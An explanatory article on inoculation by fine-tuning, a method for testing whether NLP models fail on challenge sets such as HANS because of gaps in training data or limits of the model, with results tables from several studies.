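# Fine-tuning on counterexamples to tell gaps in training data from limits of the model

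## Two explanations for a model's failure on unusual examples

Fine-tuning on counterexamples is a method for finding out why a language model fails on a particular kind of input. A model can score well on a standard test yet fail almost every time on simple examples that the test rarely contains. The training data may have held too few examples of that kind, or the model may be unable to learn what they require. To tell which, researchers briefly train the finished model on a few such examples and test it again. Much of the research concerns one task, natural language inference, and one type of error, in which a model concludes that one sentence follows from another because they share words.

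### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

Language models such as BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict parts of a very large body of ordinary text. BERT does this by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task. BERT gets most of its knowledge of English grammar from pretraining, but it has to learn from fine-tuning which parts of that knowledge the task requires.

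In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradiction, and neutral (the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out). Most of the experiments use the MultiNLI corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) compiled from ten genres of written and spoken English in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its training set holds about 393,000 pairs. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that crowdworkers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis to go with it.

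That procedure left a pattern in the data. Workers can write an entailed sentence quickly by reusing the words of the premise, and many seem to have done so. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, did their own count and got nearly the same figures, 2,139 and 241.

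A model that answers "entailment" whenever it finds full word overlap is therefore right on about nine in ten such pairs. This rule is a heuristic, a shortcut that works on most of the training examples it applies to but is not valid for the task. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer", although the two sentences contain the same words. This pair is a counterexample, meaning a correctly labelled example that the heuristic gets wrong. Only about one MNLI training pair in 1,500 is a counterexample to the overlap rule, so training does little to move the model towards a better rule.

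The original MNLI test set has the same weakness, because it comes from the same source and counterexamples are just as rare in it. A model can follow the overlap rule and lose almost no accuracy on this test set. To detect the rule, researchers need a challenge set, which is a test set of examples that reveal whether a model uses a suspected heuristic.

### HANS and the 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues built such a set and named it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three heuristics:

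- The lexical overlap heuristic treats a premise as entailing any hypothesis made from its words. Under this rule "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- The subsequence heuristic treats a premise as entailing any unbroken run of its words. Under this rule "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic treats a premise as entailing any complete grammatical unit inside it. Under this rule "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

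Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also overlaps fully with the premise. To keep the tests separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no example for a broader heuristic also fell under a narrower one. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the thirty templates, for a total of 30,000. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

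HANS has two controls that matter for the diagnosis. Its nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either direction, which excludes pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where common sense alone would reveal the answer. Every verb also occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern the templates need. A model that fails on HANS has therefore had a chance to learn the verbs, but it has seldom seen an MNLI example in which the arrangement of familiar words decides the label.

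McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) compares the words of the two sentences without using their order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure that it receives as part of its input. BERT performed best of the four on MNLI and was the only one with pretraining of the kind described above.

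| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, heuristic gives the right answer | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Nine of the twelve scores in the last three columns are below 10%, while guessing between the two labels would give 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model is consistently applying a rule that is wrong for these examples. BERT's scores are averages over subcases with very different results. It scored 39% on sentences with a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% on the plain subject/object swap, as in the lawyer-and-actor case.

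People find HANS harder than MNLI but do not fail in this way. The 95 crowdworkers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept averaged 76% accuracy on HANS, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so word overlap does not seem to have caused their mistakes.

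In HANS, the heuristic is inferred from a pattern of errors, but other researchers have since tested it by intervention. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model rewrite MNLI pairs so that the word overlap fell below a threshold while the correct label stayed the same. After the edits, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI, assigned a lower probability to entailment. Since the relation between the sentences had not changed, the overlap itself must have contributed to the higher original probability.

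Larger models can show the same pattern after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. Both scored 92–93% on MNLI with the labels reduced to two, and over 99% on the HANS pairs where entailment is correct. On the HANS pairs where it is not, they scored 39% and 45%. GPT-4o did better on HANS without fine-tuning, scoring 82% on the full dataset and 91% on MNLI in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). But GPT-4o also differs from the other two models in its pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence that fine-tuning on MNLI caused the difference.

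### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model can fail on unusual examples for two broad reasons. The first is a data gap, where the training set contains too few relevant examples and the model would have learned the right rule from more of them. The second is a model limitation, where the model fails even after training on relevant examples because it cannot represent or learn what they require. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, called these "dataset weakness" and "model weakness" and pointed out that a single failure can involve both.

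The challenge score cannot separate the two explanations. On the subject/object swap, DA and BERT both scored 0%. DA has no access to word order, so it cannot distinguish "The actor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the actor". It must give the same label when the premise is paired with an exact copy of itself, where entailment is correct, and when the premise is paired with the swapped version, where entailment is wrong. No amount of training data can fix that. BERT does receive the position of every word, and nothing in its design prevents it from telling the two sentences apart, so it could perhaps have succeeded.

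Telling these cases apart requires an experiment that changes the training data but not the model. Liu and colleagues proposed inoculation by fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little longer on a few challenge examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different technique with a similar name, "inoculation prompting". This second technique adds an instruction to the training data that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the trait appears less often later, when the instruction is absent.

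### Indirect evidence from the baseline models

McCoy and colleagues drew two arguments from their baseline comparison, which included no such experiment. They started with SPINN, which was trained on the same MNLI pairs as DA and ESIM but did better than both on examples where the subsequence and constituent heuristics fail. They reasoned that MNLI must contain some evidence against those heuristics, and that SPINN's tree structure let it use evidence that the other two missed. If so, the failures of DA and ESIM are partly due to their architecture.

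The argument is valid, but the effect is small. SPINN scored 6% and 11%, against 1–3% for DA and ESIM. Most of its lead on the constituent cases comes from two of the five subcases, clauses introduced by words like "unless" (29%) and sentences joined by "or" (20%). SPINN was also slightly less accurate than the others where entailment was the right answer, so some of the lead might come from a weaker general tendency to answer "entailment". Unlike the others, SPINN also received the grammatical structure from an external parser.

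Their other argument, about BERT, suggests that the training data was at fault. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, had tested BERT on subject-verb agreement before any fine-tuning. He hid the verb in a natural sentence and checked whether BERT gave a higher score to the correct form, say "have", than to the incorrect one, "has". When one to four nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb, the base version of BERT chose correctly 96–97% of the time. This requires finding the verb's subject and, McCoy and colleagues argued, at least distinguishing subject from object, yet BERT scored 0% on the HANS examples that test this distinction. They thought fine-tuning on MNLI was unlikely to have erased the distinction, since MNLI is far smaller than the pretraining corpus. They considered it more likely that BERT still had the information and that MNLI had not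 made clear how it bears on inference.

The strength of this evidence depends on how general BERT's grasp of agreement is. When Goldberg made the sentences nonsensical by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type, the score dropped to 83%. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, ran a finer-grained test on nonsense sentences and found that BERT handled simple structures but failed when even one distracting noun came between the subject and the verb. Some of its success on natural text may therefore depend on which words usually go together. Agreement tests also don't measure the further step from choosing a verb form to comparing who did what in two separate sentences. The evidence makes a data gap the more likely explanation for BERT's failure on the swap, but it doesn't rule out a limit of the model.

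### Missing information and unused information

The argument from agreement depends on the difference between a model that lacks the information it needs, as DA lacks word order, and one that has the information in its internal representation of the sentence but does not use it to choose a label. The phrase "model limitation" tends to hide this difference. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) proposed two corresponding hypotheses about BERT. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pretraining never gave BERT some of the necessary syntax. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT extracts the syntax but does not apply it, because few MNLI examples show that it matters.

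If BERT only lacks the connection, a few examples of one construction should be enough to teach it, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If BERT lacks the syntax, it has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, which should take many more examples and bring little improvement elsewhere. Both explanations can hold for the same model, since it may have learned some constructions in pretraining but not others.

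Unused information is hard to classify as either a data problem or a model problem. Min and colleagues attribute it to a scarcity of examples, which makes it a data gap. But if the information stays unused after examples are added, for instance because word overlap is still much easier to learn, the problem is how the model learns. Whether a dataset has too few counterexamples therefore depends partly on the learner. Min and colleagues also note that a person would be unlikely to ignore syntax altogether, even if the overlap rule worked on nearly every training example.

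The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the

 training data has a gap, someone has to write or generate the missing cases deliberately. McCoy and colleagues expected any NLI dataset that crowdworkers produce in the MNLI way to favour the same heuristics, so another 100,000 such pairs would mostly reinforce them. If the model itself is limited, money spent on new data is largely wasted, and the model needs a different architecture or different pretraining. A team that mistakes a data gap for a model limitation could discard a capable model when a few hundred well-chosen sentences would have fixed the fault.

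## The basic test: brief fine-tuning on the failed examples

Inoculation by fine-tuning gives such a team a cheap check before it spends money on either remedy. The name compares the model to a patient and the challenge examples to a small dose of a pathogen. Liu and colleagues tried the method on six challenge sets published by other researchers, with at least two models on each.

### The procedure

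The test requires a model that has finished training on the original data, the original test set, and a challenge set large enough to divide. It has six steps:

1. Split the challenge set into a small training part and a test part that the model never trains on.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test part. The difference is the performance gap.
3. Draw several fine-tuning sets of growing size from the training part, so that each one contains all the smaller ones.
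4. For each size, take a copy of the finished model and continue training it on those challenge examples alone.
5. Stop when accuracy on the original development set (held-out data from the original source, kept for tuning) has not improved for five passes through the fine-tuning examples.
6. Measure both accuracies again.

Liu and colleagues drew at most 1,000 examples from each challenge set, about 0.25% of the size of the MNLI training set. Each larger fine-tuning set contains the smaller ones, so a better score at 500 examples than at 100 comes from the 400 added examples and not from replacing the first 100 with better ones.

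They used the score on the original development set to decide when to stop training, because this requires no challenge examples beyond the stated number and checks that the model has not completely forgotten its original task. As a side effect, if that score falls from the start, training stops after about five passes, whether or not the model has finished learning the challenge examples.

They tried several learning rates at every dose. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. They reported the challenge score from the rate that did best on the challenge set. Choosing the rate this way gives the model a good chance to recover, so a failure to recover is stronger evidence of a limit in the model. It also makes recoveries look slightly better than they would with a rate fixed in advance.

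### The three outcomes

Liu and colleagues distinguish three results, which they number 1 to 3:

- Clean recovery (Outcome 1): the challenge score rises to the level of the original score, or nearly so, and the original score stays high. They take this as a sign that the original dataset lacked variety and that the challenge set did not expose a weakness in this type of model. In other words, the failure was due to a data gap.
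- No recovery (Outcome 2): neither score changes. They take this as a sign of a model limitation, since the model could not adapt even after some exposure.
- Loss on the original test (Outcome 3): the original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. They find this case less clear. Fine-tuning has pushed the model towards data that somehow conflicts with the original data. The labels might occur in different proportions, for example, or one dataset might contain a superficial clue to the label that the other lacks.

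Many real results fall between these categories, and no numerical threshold defines a closed gap. Reporting how much of the gap closed, and how much performance the model lost elsewhere, is therefore more informative than reporting only the category.

### Measuring the recovery

The share of the gap closed is:

(challenge accuracy after − challenge accuracy before) ÷ (original accuracy before − challenge accuracy before)

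In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge set before inoculation, a gap of 30 points. Afterwards it scores 79% and 77%. The challenge score has risen by 27 points, which is 90% of the initial gap, while the original test score has fallen by one point.

The formula uses the original-test accuracy from before inoculation because a drop in that accuracy would also narrow the gap between the two tests. Suppose another model starts at the same 80% and 50% and ends at 60% on both. The scores are now equal, but the challenge score has risen by only a third of the initial gap, and the model has lost 20 points on its original task. The change on the original test should therefore always be reported next to the share of the gap closed.

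The formula also assumes that the original accuracy is a sensible target for the challenge set. If the challenge examples are easier than the original ones, the share can exceed 100%. If the challenge labels are unreliable, even a perfect learner may not reach the original accuracy.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) includes a clear case of the second problem, in a model that measures a fetus's head on ultrasound images. The model's average error against the hospital record was 17.06 mm. The hand-drawn tracings used for fine-tuning differed from the record by 10.44 mm, so a model that copied them perfectly would have improved by only about 6.6 mm. The best fine-tuned version achieved about a fifth of that improvement, reducing the original error by about 8%.

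### Results on six challenge sets

Five of the six sets test NLI. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built them for *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, and designed each to target a suspected weakness. Liu and colleagues ran them on ESIM and DA, two of the models that later failed on HANS.

The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, comes from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). In the original SQuAD test, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. Jia and Liang added a distractor to the paragraph, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. The distractor is about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The two models here were BiDAF and QANet, both built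 for reading comprehension. Their scores are in F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Challenge set | What is unusual about the examples | Effect on the gap | Effect on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples; DA also closes it quickly | Score stays high |
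| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples; DA also closes it quickly | Score stays high |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word, such as "ordets" for "orders" | No substantial recovery in either model | No change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | No substantial recovery in either model | No change |
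| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Closes fully, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for DA | Substantial loss in both models |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distractor sentence added to the paragraph | BiDAF closes over 60% with 400 examples; QANet shows the same trend | BiDAF loses about 7%; QANet also loses |

On the standard reading, the models failed the word overlap and negation sets because of gaps in their training data, and the spelling and length sets because of limits in the models themselves. The other two sets are unclear, because the models recovered on them but lost accuracy on the original test.

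The word overlap and negation failures are data gaps, but fixing them shows little about how the models handle language. Each set adds a fixed, meaningless phrase to every hypothesis. Training on MNLI had not taught the models to ignore such a phrase, and about 100 examples were enough to do so. Because a model can close this gap by ignoring a few fixed words, the result does not show whether ESIM could learn to handle the HANS examples, where the same words appear in a different arrangement.

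Liu and colleagues tested whether ESIM failed on spelling errors because it looks up each word as a unit and so has no useful entry for a misspelling such as "ordets". They built a version that also processes the letters of each word, but its performance did not recover after fine-tuning either. They concluded that the weakness went beyond how ESIM represents words, although fine-tuning can also fail because of the training procedure or too few examples.

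### Recovery through shortcuts in the challenge set

The numerical reasoning result looks surprising. Naik and colleagues had concluded that NLI models could not reason about quantities, yet ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples. A typical pair states that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and asks whether he has less than 750 pounds. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and looked for an easier way to get the answers. They found that three rules based on the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of the set correctly:

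| Rule, applied in this order | Examples covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence contains either phrase: answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| The hypothesis contains one of them: answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only the premise contains one of them: answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

None of these rules involves comparing two numbers. The second gives the wrong answer for Tim's cement, where the right answer is entailment because 350 pounds is less than 750. A model could therefore recover on this set by replacing one heuristic with another. This would also explain the drop in performance on the original test, since "more than" in an ordinary MNLI hypothesis doesn't indicate that the pair is neutral.

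Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw, because the distractor is always the last sentence of the paragraph. Jia and Liang had already found that models trained on these examples learn to ignore the last sentence. This works on the challenge set but hurts performance on ordinary paragraphs, where the last sentence may contain the answer. The 60% recovery is therefore poor evidence that BiDAF learned to tell a relevant sentence from a merely similar one. A fairer split, in which the shortcut fails on the test examples, can reverse such a conclusion.

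Uneven labels produce a more extreme version of the same pattern. Naik and colleagues also built a set about antonyms in which every pair is a contradiction. A model fine-tuned on it can score well on the challenge set by always answering "contradiction", but this would ruin its score on the original set. Liu and colleagues therefore left the antonym set out of their main analysis and warned that the method needs reasonably balanced labels.

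The length mismatch result is weak for another reason. Before inoculation, ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on this set than on the original test. The gap persisted after inoculation, so the result technically counts as no recovery, but such a small gap is little evidence of a fundamental weakness in ESIM.

### Choosing a model by both scores

The drop in the original test score depends partly on the fine-tuning settings. To account for this, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed a variant called lossless inoculation in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they fine-tuned many copies of a model with different settings and kept the copy with the highest average of its original and challenge scores. They noted that the other copies often lost much of their performance on the original task.

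They used 50 to 3,000 examples from eight computer-generated challenge sets. Six covered basic logic, such as negation, counting and comparison. The other two covered monotonicity, which concerns when a word can be replaced by a more general or more specific one. "All dogs danced", for instance, entails "All poodles danced" but not "All mammals danced". Before inoculation BERT averaged 47% on the logic sets and 63% on the monotonicity sets. The scores afterwards were:

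| Model | Logic sets | Monotonicity sets | MNLI | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 83.7% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | 72.0% | −5.9 points |
| DA | 71.7% | 93.5% | 66.1% | −6.7 points |

BERT's result is close to a clean recovery, which suggests a data gap. The other two models mastered monotonicity but lost substantial accuracy on MNLI when trained on comparisons. For DA, Richardson and colleagues suspected a limit of the architecture, because comparisons such as "John is taller than Gordon" depend on word order, which DA ignores. This gives a reason to suspect such a limit that is independent of the inoculation scores.

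"Lossless" fine-tuning aims to preserve the original score but doesn't guarantee it, because the average counts a point gained on the challenge set the same as a point lost on the original test. A copy that gains 40 points and loses 10 therefore beats one that gains 18 and loses none. Richardson and colleagues mention the alternative of maximising the challenge score while limiting how far the original score may fall. Researchers have nonetheless continued to use the average. For example, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) applies it to a challenge set about negation, with SNLI, an older NLI dataset, as the original task.

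### Inoculation on tabular reasoning

Two later studies applied the test to a large version of RoBERTa on INFOTABS, an NLI dataset in which the premise is a Wikipedia table, such as the facts about a music album, and the hypothesis is a sentence. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) suspected that the model relied on the wording of the hypothesis and on facts learned in pretraining, and often ignored the table.

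They built two challenge sets to test this. In one they edited the hypothesis, for example by changing an album's length from 46 to 56 minutes so that a true statement became false. In the other they edited the table so that it contradicted the real world and the model could not answer from memory. Each set also has examples where the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. They fine-tuned on 100, 200 and 300 examples. For each set, the table below gives the results for the number of examples that produced the largest gain where the label changes, which was 100 for edited hypotheses and 300 for edited tables.

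| Test examples | Edited hypotheses, before | After | Edited tables, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the label | 51.5% | 57.9% | 44.0% | 52.1% |
| The edit leaves the label unchanged | 69.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| The same kinds of pair, unedited | 68.9% | 68.1% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| Full original test set | 74.9% | 67.4% | 74.9% | 67.3% |

If we use the score on the unedited pairs as the original score, the model closed about 37% of the gap on edited hypotheses and 29% on edited tables. It lost more than seven points on the full original test in both cases. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues classed both results as Outcome 3 and concluded that the task needs better models or better training methods.

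After fine-tuning on edited hypotheses, accuracy fell by less than a point on the unedited pairs, which are all entailments or contradictions, but by over seven points on the full original test, which also contains neutral pairs. The edited examples include no neutral pairs, so fine-tuning probably made the model answer "neutral" too rarely. If so, much of the loss comes from the missing label, as with the antonym set, and is weak evidence about how well the model reasons over tables. This explanation works less well for edited tables, where accuracy on the unedited pairs fell by more than six points.

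The recovery is hard to interpret too. On edited hypotheses, training on 200 or 300 examples gave no more improvement than training on 100, which is closer to what a model limitation would produce. For edited tables, the annotators estimated that only about 87% of their own test labels were correct, so the model could not have reached a perfect score. The same 100 edited hypotheses raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on edited versions of pairs from the model's own training set, but by only six points on unseen pairs. Testing only on familiar pairs would therefore have made the recovery look much larger than it was.

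Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, fine-tuned the same kind of model on 500 examples of each of five edits to the hypothesis. It scored 72.7% on the original test beforehand. The shares below follow from their scores and the formula above:

| Edit to the hypothesis | Challenge score before | After | Share of gap closed | Change on the original test |
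|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 46.9% | 71.9% | 97% | −5.8 points |
| Misspelling | 57.3% | 59.2% | 12% | +2.6 points |
| Paraphrase | 67.1% | 66.8% | None | +0.8 points |
| Number | 67.2% | 85.4% | 330% | −10.7 points |
| Place name | 70.2% | 86.1% | 631% | −16.9 points |

Inoculation again did little for misspellings, as with ESIM and DA. The shares for numbers and place names are too large to be meaningful, because the gaps were small and the challenge scores ended well above the original score. Fine-tuning on numbers alone also raised the place-name score to 83%, and fine-tuning on place names raised the number score to almost 85%. A general tendency to answer "contradiction" could explain these gains, because changing a number or place in a true statement usually makes it false. It would also explain the heavy losses on the original test.

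The losses depended on the mix of examples used for fine-tuning. When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all five kinds of edit together, with 500 examples of each, it scored 72.6% on the original test, almost the same as before. Its negation score reached 66%, compared with 72% after fine-tuning on negation examples alone. The loss from fine-tuning on negation alone therefore seems to have been largely because the fine-tuning set was so narrow. The mixture still lowered accuracy on tables about new topics from 62% to 59%.

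### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have applied the same reasoning well beyond NLI, usually without the full procedure. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025), Fu, González and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's models could read analogue clocks. An early version of GPT-4o could not, but after fine-tuning on synthetic clock images it read unseen ones fairly accurately. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the model's training data had lacked clocks showing a wide range of times.

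GPT-4.1 could already read ordinary clocks, so researchers made harder ones with either a distorted dial or thin, arrow-tipped hands. They fine-tuned the model on 300 images of each kind. Its average error fell from 232 to 34 seconds on ordinary clocks, from 1,381 to 784 on distorted dials, and from 3,727 to 2,894 on clocks with altered hands. Measured against the original 232 seconds on ordinary clocks, fine-tuning closed about half the gap for distorted dials and a quarter for altered hands. In 45 of the 144 altered-hand images that the researchers could analyse, the model mixed up the functions of the hands, which can put the answer out by hours.

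Fu and colleagues inferred that the model had memorised patterns instead of learning to tell the time in general. They measured only clock reading, so their results don't show whether the recovery damaged other abilities.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) includes a test of this kind on language models that abandon their answers under persuasion. Six models were each fine-tuned on 400 of their own failures and tested on another 100. In ten of twelve combinations of model and condition, accuracy on the underlying questions stayed at 87% or higher. Recovery varied widely between models. For Llama 3.3 70B and the 7B version of Qwen, an instruction in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Those two models could evidently resist persuasion better than their fine-tuning results suggested, so a weak recovery there would be poor evidence of a model limitation.

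*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to the original design, with three amounts of fine-tuning data and several measurements at each. The researchers fine-tuned a simulator-trained driving model on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 images from real streets, and compared it with a model of the same architecture trained on real data from the start. After 20,000 images, 75% of the gap in the stability of the driving plan had closed. But after 1,000 images the model had become 2.4 times as sensitive to darkened images and 3.4 times as sensitive to compressed ones, and those gaps did not close.

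The researchers also checked whether the lower sensitivity at larger doses was a real improvement, since a model that relies less on its camera will also react less to a damaged image. They replaced the camera image with a plain grey frame and measured how much the driving plan changed. At every dose the plan changed less, and the drop was larger than variation between training runs could explain, so part of the apparent repair came from the model relying less on the camera.

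## Designing examples so that success shows real learning

A model that recovers after inoculation may have learned the phenomenon the examples illustrate, or only the quirks of one challenge set. In Liu and colleagues' numerical set, the phrases "more than" and "less than" predicted most of the labels, so a model could have recovered by learning those cues alone. Testing on held-out examples from the same set does little to rule this out, because they usually share the quirks of the training examples. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Diversify Your Datasets* and built challenge sets whose training and test parts differ in controlled ways.

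### Rules for the examples

Five rules follow from the problem:

- Balance the labels, so that a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer.
- Add no new cue. No single word, phrase or position should predict the label.
- Vary the wording and grammar, so that the model can't tie what it learns to a few sentence shapes.
- Test on templates, words or number ranges that the fine-tuning examples don't contain.
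- Make sure that the fine-tuning examples, together with what the model already knows, are enough to solve the test examples.

Unbalanced labels or new cues can make a limited model look capable. A model that is able to learn the task can also fail because the fine-tuning examples contain too little information.

A simple check for cues is to train a separate model on only one sentence of each pair. Without the other sentence it cannot judge how the two are related, so any score above chance comes from cues. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ran this check on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT. The model scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone, where chance is about 33%, and 89.4% from both sentences. To find the phrases responsible, he scored each two-word phrase *w* for each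 label *l*:

log(count of *w* with *l*) × log(P(*l* given *w*) ÷ P(*l*))

A phrase scores highly for a label if it is common and makes that label much more likely than usual. The top phrase for contradiction was "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times with that label and never with any other.

Richardson and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on their logic and monotonicity sets. It scored 49% on logic and 57% on monotonicity, while always giving the most common label would score about 34%. The hypotheses therefore contain some cues to the label, but these scores are far below the 98% that BERT reached on both sets after inoculation. The logic test sentences also used names of people and places that were absent from training. On monotonicity, BERT still did well when every noun and verb was new.

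But the sentence patterns stayed the same. When Richardson and colleagues trained models on these sets alone, without MNLI, the models mastered most of them but scored below chance on standard NLI tests and did just as badly on a hand-written diagnostic test that covers many of the same logical phenomena. A model can evidently master logic in one set of templates and fail to apply it to ordinary sentences, so BERT's near-perfect recovery is weaker evidence of general logical skill than it seems.

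### Making sure the task is solvable

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) made the last of the five rules precise. Their condition applies to tasks where the answer for a whole expression depends on the answers for its parts, as in arithmetic. They imagine a simple learner that memorises the output for each input at every step of the calculation. A training set is fair if this learner would solve every possible example. To guarantee this, the training examples must show each operation with every input it can receive.

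Their small example uses three logical operations. "Not" reverses a truth value, "same" leaves it unchanged, and the arrow means "if … then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. Four of the eight possible expressions are enough for training:

| Training example | Value | Test example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| true → same(false) | false | true → not(true) | false |
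| true → not(false) | true | true → same(true) | true |
| false → not(true) | true | false → not(false) | true |
| false → same(true) | true | false → same(false) | true |

The first test example, true → not(true), is new, but the learner has already seen both of its steps. The third training example shows that not(true) is false, and the first shows that true → false is false. To combine these steps, the learner must also receive the intermediate results, such as the value of not(true). Without the third training example, the learner could not tell "not" from an operation that always gives "true".

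Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger fair task from made-up words arranged like English sentences. In a typical pair, put into English, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". They trained six models on 500,000 pairs with balanced labels and supplied the intermediate results. Four standard designs scored between 47% and 54% on new combinations, although one had reached 98% on its training data. The other two models, which combine the premise and hypothesis piece by piece following a shared grammatical tree, scored 80% and 90%.

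Because the training data were provably sufficient, Geiger and colleagues could attribute the four standard models' failures to their architecture. Doubling the size of the word representations made almost no difference. None of the six models was pretrained, though, so the result does not extend to BERT.

Geiger and colleagues also showed that some earlier tests were unfair. In one, the researcher removed every training example with a certain combination of quantifiers (words like "every" and "some") and then tested the models on that combination. We can't conclude anything about a model from its failure on this test, because several rules fit the training data equally well. It is harder to show that a test is fair for a pretrained model, because pretraining may supply some of the missing information and nobody can list everything the model learned from it.

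### Datives and numbers

Rozen and colleagues studied two phenomena with a BERT model trained on MNLI. Dative alternation is the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", which mean the same. The other phenomenon is numerical comparison: if a table has 3 apples on it, it follows that it has more than 2. They built the examples in five steps:

1. They searched the MNLI training set for suitable premises and chose among them by hand. One was "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases."
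2. They replaced at least four parts of each premise with empty slots, keeping the words that matter to the phenomenon, here "lend".
3. Crowdworkers filled each slot separately, with phrases at most one word longer or shorter than the original. The researchers checked the results and kept six for each slot.
4. They combined the phrases in every possible way, which produced hundreds of premises per template. One was "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land."
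5. They generated the hypotheses by rule. An entailed dative hypothesis either switches the construction ("lend some of their land to Italy") or leaves out the recipient. A contradictory one leaves out the thing lent, so that the allies "have promised to lend Italy". For numbers, they changed the quantity and the choice of "more than", "less than" or neither.

This produced 91,000 dative examples from 28 templates and 602,000 number examples from 30. Before inoculation, BERT failed on both:

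| Test set | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Datives | 99.9% | (none) | 2.3% | 50.8% |
| Numbers | 50.3% | 1.7% | 55.3% | 39.8% |

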